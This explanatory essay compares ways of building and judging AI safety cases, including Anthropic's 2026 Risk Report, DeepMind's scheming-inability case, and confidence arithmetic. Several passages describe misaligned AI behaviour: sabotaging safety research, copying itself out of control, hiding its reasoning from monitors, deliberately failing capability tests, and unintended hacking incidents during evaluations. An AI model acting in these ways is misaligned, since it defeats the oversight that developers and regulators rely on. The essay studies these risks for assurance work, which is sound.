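A reviewer could also challenge the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights. The earlier figures were a 5 per cent chance of theft and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a pandemic after it, so theft alone would contribute a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the limit. Under Aven's test, the reviewer would only need to show that the company had no good evidence for its assumption, without estimating either number.

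The company might do better to base the case on something researchers can study directly. Suppose it removed dangerous biology from the training data, and tests found that the model gave no useful help. The case would then depend on whether those tests could detect hidden knowledge in the model, rather than on guesses about how many people would try to start a pandemic.

The same news can therefore affect the three cases differently:

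| News | Limit on expected loss | Limit on trillion-dollar losses | Small probability and strong knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of fraud cost $500 million each | Claim fails | No effect | No effect on the pandemic claim |
| An unlisted kind of incident does $1 million of damage | Almost no effect | Company must re-examine its list | Understanding looks weaker |
| Experts' pandemic estimates move further apart, but their average stays the same | No effect | No effect if the limit applies to the average | Knowledge looks weaker |

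### Why a safety case can't replace a risk model

All three cases started from a list of scenarios with probabilities and damages. Touzet and colleagues worry that AI researchers treat safety cases as a substitute for producing such a list. A risk modeler follows the paths from a hazard to the harms it could cause and estimates how likely and severe those harms are. The writer of a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for the minimum evidence needed to support it credibly. Even a perfect safety case might leave many paths to harm unexplored.

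They also criticise "substitution", which means replacing an untestable claim with a related testable one. The company did this when it tested its filter 29 times instead of measuring how often pandemics happen. Substitution is often unavoidable, but the test result applies to pandemics only if attackers have to go through the filter. A risk model that included theft of the weights would show that they can bypass it.

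Touzet and colleagues would use the risk model as evidence within the safety case, for example to support a claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the main hazards. This is a sensible use of a risk model, though some safety cases need less modelling. If an AI model plainly can't give useful help with a virus, its developer doesn't need to estimate how many terrorists would ask for it. If the AI model can help, the developer needs a risk model to combine the number of attackers with the strength of the safeguards.

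### Does arguing for safety hide danger?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has a more basic objection to safety cases. Her main criticism, as Touzet and colleagues report it, is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to prove that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and may unknowingly overlook other evidence. Leveson thinks they would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she also observes that industries differ greatly in what evidence they require before accepting a system as safe.

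Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and uses the loss to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

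The Nimrod safety case shows that a long document can give false reassurance. It doesn't show that the method makes people less safe, since the same organisation might have been equally careless in another format. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

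Listing defeaters is only a partial remedy, because a company that chooses its own may pick ones it can easily answer. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also look at a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both would work badly. A separate team whose job was to find a fatal flaw would have a reason to look for the evidence that Leveson expects the company to miss.

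The definition of risk also affects how much bias a safety case allows. Under the limit on expected loss, the writer can favour the lower end of every estimate. Under the trillion-dollar limit, the writer can also leave out a scenario. Under Aven's test, the writer could also be tempted to rate weak knowledge as strong, but the company must state specific grounds for its rating, which an opponent can challenge.

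### Starting the case before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but little of the method. In their view, developers usually wait until a model exists, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers point to design decisions that reduced the chance of harm, and the fact that an aircraft didn't crash in tests is only one part of their argument.

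They propose starting the safety case when development begins and updating it until the system is retired. The developer would keep a log of hazards and try to eliminate each one or, failing that, reduce its probability or severity. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They also want industry standards for AI hazards that, like those in carmaking, set stricter safety requirements for greater risks.

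To stop a model from helping with weapons, for example, the developer would start by removing dangerous material from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. It would next train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and then train it to reason about safety rules before answering. The safety case would record why each step wasn't enough and what risk was left. It would also record new problems the steps caused, such as the tendency of models trained on people's ratings to flatter users.

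Their sample safety case covers two hazards: help with weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. For each, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards. It is meant as an illustration and would not satisfy any version of the fictional regulator. It contains no estimate of expected loss or the probability of a catastrophe, and no argument that these two hazards are the only important ones. The diagram has places for statements of confidence, which the developer would have to fill in.

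The proposals partly respond to critics of safety cases within AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting such evidence throughout development. Dillon Bowen and colleagues worried that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues answer that military engineers keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

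These replies defend the traditional method well, but they leave a difficulty for AI. Aircraft engineers understand how a thicker wing spar affects the chance of a crash, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI. For now, an AI safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model than an aircraft safety case would.

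### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's recent reports are among the most detailed arguments by a developer that its models are safe enough. They grew out of the company's *2025 pilot risk report*. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a team member says the team defended a few dozen small claims, then wrote a couple of pages of argument for each of nine pathways to harm.

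The August 2026 *Risk Report* runs to 186 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument about misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It divides most of the total by type of misalignment and breaks each part into three factors:

Remaining expected harm = P(misalignment) × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

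This is the product definition with a separate factor for safeguards. But Anthropic describes the factors mostly in words. Phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" can't be multiplied, so the formula organises the argument but doesn't produce a total.

The report also uses scenarios. It lists eight pathways to harm, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that help later models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. One of its main claims, that this threat modelling is sufficient, is a version of the completeness argument. Mowshowitz disputes it, arguing that Anthropic prepared its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a danger it hasn't thought of. He adds that the threat model focuses on intentional harm, while much of the harm in OpenAI's recent incidents was incidental.

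Strength of knowledge affects the final rating. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the listed pathways was "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" rather than "very low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic later gave the same reason for raising its overall rating. The higher rating therefore reflects weaker knowledge, but a reader who saw only the word "low" might think Anthropic had found that harm was more likely.

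The report in effect follows the structure of the product definition, but the formula has little influence on the conclusion. Anthropic doesn't compare a total with a limit, and its doubts about the evidence determined the final rating. The report would fail the fictional regulator's first two tests for lack of numbers, and probably the third because Anthropic is uncertain.

Several of the claims also assume that the models lack strong covert abilities, meaning that they can't plan and act without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this were false. Mowshowitz applies this concern to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, the company has failed to detect it, so it probably hasn't prevented the harm either.

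Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has strong covert abilities. If it does, the chance of hidden misalignment is 20 per cent and safeguards miss 90 per cent of the harm. If it doesn't, those figures are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Averaged over all cases, safeguards miss 18 per cent of the harm. The formula should use the average over only the cases where hidden misalignment exists, which is 65 per cent.

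Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one. Mowshowitz replies that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

Evidence can also be narrower than it looks. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. Feakins and colleagues argue that the history of a model's development matters too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic disclosed it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This could teach a model to hide its reasoning, and would make monitoring that relies on that reasoning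 less trustworthy.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into "the case for risk", which is close to what Leveson recommends. But the main claims about misalignment are all that risks are low, unlikely or under control, so readers still depend on critics to make the opposing case. GovAI welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

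Outside reviewers can check more if they have access to private evidence. METR examined part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For that review, it had access to five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

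## How doubt about a safety case is expressed

A reviewer who finds weaknesses in a safety case has to tell the regulator how much they matter. This is hardest when the estimated chance of disaster is very small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far larger.

### Small probabilities from fallible arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

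P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and estimates that the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw therefore contributes a one in ten million chance of disaster. The case in which the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion, so the total is still about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

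The same arithmetic can change whether the AI release meets the regulator's limit. After improving its filter, the company estimated the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the company's argument for this estimate is flawed, and that the true figure would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is about 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Cutting the company's estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the overall chance. To meet the limit, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.9 per cent.

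Ord and colleagues cite evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. These rates are only a loose guide to safety cases, but they make a flaw rate of one in a million hard to believe.

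A safety case can have a flaw in its calculations, its model or the theory behind the model. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An AI safety case would have the same kind of flaw if it left out the possibility that someone steals the AI system's weights.

Finding a flaw in a safety case doesn't always reveal a danger. One analysis put the yearly chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven would produce planet-destroying "strange matter" below two in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, even though nobody could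 have observed anything else. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion.

Doubt about an argument can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. An estimate near 50 per cent could move as easily in either direction. A serious difficulty is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a formula of the same form, in which this term is the risk without the argument. This interpretation helps because reviewers can ask what they would have believed before reading the safety case. For the AI release, the term might be the company's estimate before it improved the filter, 1 in 10,000. With a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the overall chance would then be about 6 in a million, and the case would pass.

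A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. If the company also argued that its model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and each argument had a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 per cent. But if both arguments relied on tests that the model could recognise and deliberately fail, both could be wrong for the same reason.

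### Adding up many small doubts

A long safety case can be wrong in many places. Suppose it depends on twenty claims all being true, and the company is 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent.

If the twenty claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. It is 80 per cent if no two claims can be false together, because the twenty 1 per cent doubts then add up to 20 per cent. It is 99 per cent if the claims are all true or all false together, perhaps because each assumes that the model can't hide its abilities. The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because every safeguard may fail at once in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

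Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. This part claimed that a developer would take its system offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and switch off the system within one more. This fragment has seven components, including the justification for each step. Multiplying illustrative confidence levels for the components gave about 20 per cent confidence in the fragment, and a more cautious method that adds up the doubts gave zero. For 95 per cent confidence in the fragment, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component.

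Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such levels for AI, and a full safety case would have many more components. They also fault the arithmetic because a writer who replaces one vague claim with ten carefully checked steps will usually get a lower score. Some assessors may correct for this by hand, but others may not make the same correction.

The individual probabilities also have to be estimated. Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi study that uses language models as the experts, so that others can reproduce the estimates. But reproducible estimates can still be consistently wrong, and SaferAI's simulated experts later gave lower figures for quantities than its human experts did.

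A developer can also become more confident by making a weaker claim. "The chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1 per cent" is easier to defend than "the system poses no cyber risk". The weaker claim is also more useful to a regulator who uses a limit line.

### Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues took their calculations from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter way to build safety cases. Each reasoning step must follow logically from the claims below it, the evidence must meet a credibility threshold, and critics must search for defeaters. Assessors calculate probabilities only after the case passes these checks.

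Until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues compare the developers to defence lawyers and the critics to prosecutors, and say the two sides' opposite biases should partly cancel out. They also suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be right, easy to investigate and damaging to the case. If a doubt remains, the developer must assess the risk it poses and decide whether to accept it.

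That last step is hard to apply to AI. Nobody can test a model for a type of cyberattack that doesn't exist yet, so the cyber safety case relies on spotting new attacks after release. If a reviewer doubts that the monitoring is fast enough, the developer must estimate the harm from attacks the monitoring might miss, even though it chose monitoring because it couldn't foresee those attacks.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both methods nearly always give a low figure, whatever the argument looks like. They now choose a formula according to how the claims work together. For three claims with confidence levels of 90, 85 and 80 per cent, the choice matters a great deal:

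| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| It needs all three, and their doubts never overlap | 55% |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 85% |
| All cover the same ground, so the weaker two add nothing | 90% |
| Each independently addresses the whole problem | 99.7% |

The seven-day claim needs every step to succeed, so multiplication is still correct there. Two different checks for the same software fault combine differently. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent.

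Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by their confidence that the two checks are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result falls to 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the figure for testing alone. This seems too low, because an extra check shouldn't make the original test less convincing. Their formula for checks that completely overlap would give 95 per cent.

Averaging, by contrast, can overstate confidence in the whole case. If nineteen claims are each 99 per cent likely to be true and one is 50 per cent likely, the average is 97 per cent, but the chance that all twenty are true is only 41 per cent if they are independent. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that every method they examined could produce implausible results. With one method, confidence that a list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent while confidence in the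 system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such a weak claim would fail their logical checks before anyone calculated an average. This is a good answer for a claim held with 0.01 per cent confidence, but whether a claim at 70 or 80 per cent would pass depends on how sure an assessor must be before accepting a claim as true.

### Testing whether a model can scheme

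Google DeepMind published a safety case for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Gemini had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people that took about four person-months. The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely from a model that lacked an ability than from one that had it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50 per cent sure that the model lacks the ability, and a model without it fails the test 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence to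 95 per cent. If a model with the ability would deliberately fail half of the time, a failure raises confidence only to 66 per cent.

The reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers like these. They thought that the probabilities would be too subjective, that the tests overlapped, and that the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The results moderately confirmed that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The grades for situational awareness showed the same gap.

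They also disputed the theory that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody had hidden the mistake, but ordinary oversight failed to stop it. This was an accident rather than sabotage, but it weakens the claim that normal oversight would stop all but the stealthiest AI. Better tests of stealth wouldn't answer that objection.

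### The Understanding Basis

A safety case can be thorough and still be of little use if the person who relies on it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this will happen more often as companies hurry and use AI to write their documents. They propose an Understanding Basis, which contains the safety case, a description of the system and its surroundings, and four further analyses:

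- **Internal coherence:** whether the argument is logical, survives its defeaters and gives enough confidence in its conclusion.
- **Tethering:** how firmly the evidence supports the claims.
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** which simplifications are untrue but accurate enough for the decision.
- **External coherence:** whether the case agrees with outside knowledge, and whether it explains any surprising differences.

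The decision-maker also writes a Personal Understanding Statement. In it, they show that they can explain the case, challenge it, and predict how it would change if some evidence weakened. They list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive may trust an engineer's judgement on a technical point, but has to justify that trust.

The team tried the method on RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for its robots, while keeping the risk of injury very low and losses from faulty code below $10 million. DeepMind's safety case was little help because it covered use inside Google, with Google's oversight, and the earlier reviewers had read "severe harm" as more than $1 billion.

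RobotCorp's team therefore limited the agent to product development and designed new controls, including monitoring the code and ways to shut down affected systems. It also changed the decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in controls and evidence that might justify approval later. Comparing the case with guidance on human insider threats showed that the case had also ignored the possibility that the AI might influence employees or help a malicious one.

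The team listed 18 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, and rated six as high in severity. One of the six was that an AI might act faster than its overseers could respond, even if it was bad at hiding its actions. Another defeater, rated moderate, was that nobody had explained where the safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from.

This trial is reasonable evidence that the method helps people find problems, but not that it leads to safer decisions. The company was fictional, and the new controls had no test results. The case was too immature to analyze confidence or remaining risk, and nobody ran the proposed tests of decision-makers' understanding. For the evidence from DeepMind's tests, the team relied on the earlier finding that it provided weak confirmation. The team expects that arguments from inability will stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness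 that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face break-in.

### How this differs from strength of knowledge

The Understanding Basis largely overlaps with Flage and Aven's four criteria for strong knowledge. Tethering concerns the quality of the data, felicitous falsehoods concern assumptions and models, and external coherence includes agreement with other experts. Both approaches could show that a low probability estimate for a pandemic is poorly supported.

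The Understanding Basis adds a check of the reasoning. A company could have excellent data and broad expert agreement about its filter, yet draw a conclusion about stolen weights that doesn't follow. Flage and Aven's criteria might not catch this, because they apply to the knowledge behind a probability. Under their scheme, strong simplifications also make knowledge weak, whereas the new method accepts a simplification as a "felicitous falsehood" if correcting it wouldn't affect the decision. The Personal Understanding Statement covers whether the decision-maker understands the case, which neither a probability nor a rating does.

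In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) combine the two traditions. They mark a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that marking, and otherwise mark it uncertain. If the justification for a reasoning step is uncertain, the step's conclusion is also uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is.

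One example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs. Tests showed that it found cracks about as well as experts looking at the same pictures. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, so the claim that the program matches a physical inspection remains uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues allow a company to assume a weakly supported claim if it can enforce the claim or detect when it becomes false. An AI company might assume that nobody has stolen its weights if it could reliably detect a theft and act in time to prevent harm. Acting in time would be hard, because a company can't recall a stolen copy. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases, and for advanced AI it would probably return "uncertain" most of the time.

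### A number, a rating or a list?

The best argument for expressing doubt as a number is that decisions about trade-offs need one. Touzet and colleagues make this point about risk estimates, and it applies to doubt as well. Ord and colleagues' formula, for example, requires a number, so a regulator can't use it with a word like "weak". Words can also be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

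They also give an example of risk figures doing harm. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on figures that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued in an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. DeepMind's reviewers found that weighing the evidence forced them to examine it closely, but that the resulting grades "were not directly useful".

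A rating takes less work to produce than a probability and avoids false precision. But "weak confirmation" could mean a 10 per cent chance of error or a 60 per cent chance, and a developer can't tell from the phrase alone what to fix.

A list of open defeaters shows engineers what to work on. RobotCorp's engineers could work on the speed of their oversight, and a critic could check whether they had succeeded. The danger is that people will judge a safety case by counting the items on the list. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, which is the number of defeaters a team has resolved out of the total. RobotCorp's score would be 1 out of 18. The measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a company could improve its score by inventing trivial defeaters and resolving them. A regulator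 who preferred short lists would also reward companies for not looking for defeaters.

The list of defeaters should therefore come first, with the severity of each and the reasons for closing any that have been closed. Ratings can then show which main claims have weak support. A number is worth adding when the decision depends on a limit, but it need not be precise. In the pandemic example, if a flawed argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, the regulator only needs to know whether the chance of a flaw is below 0.9 per cent. A reviewer with six serious defeaters still open, as at RobotCorp, would have no good grounds for saying it was.
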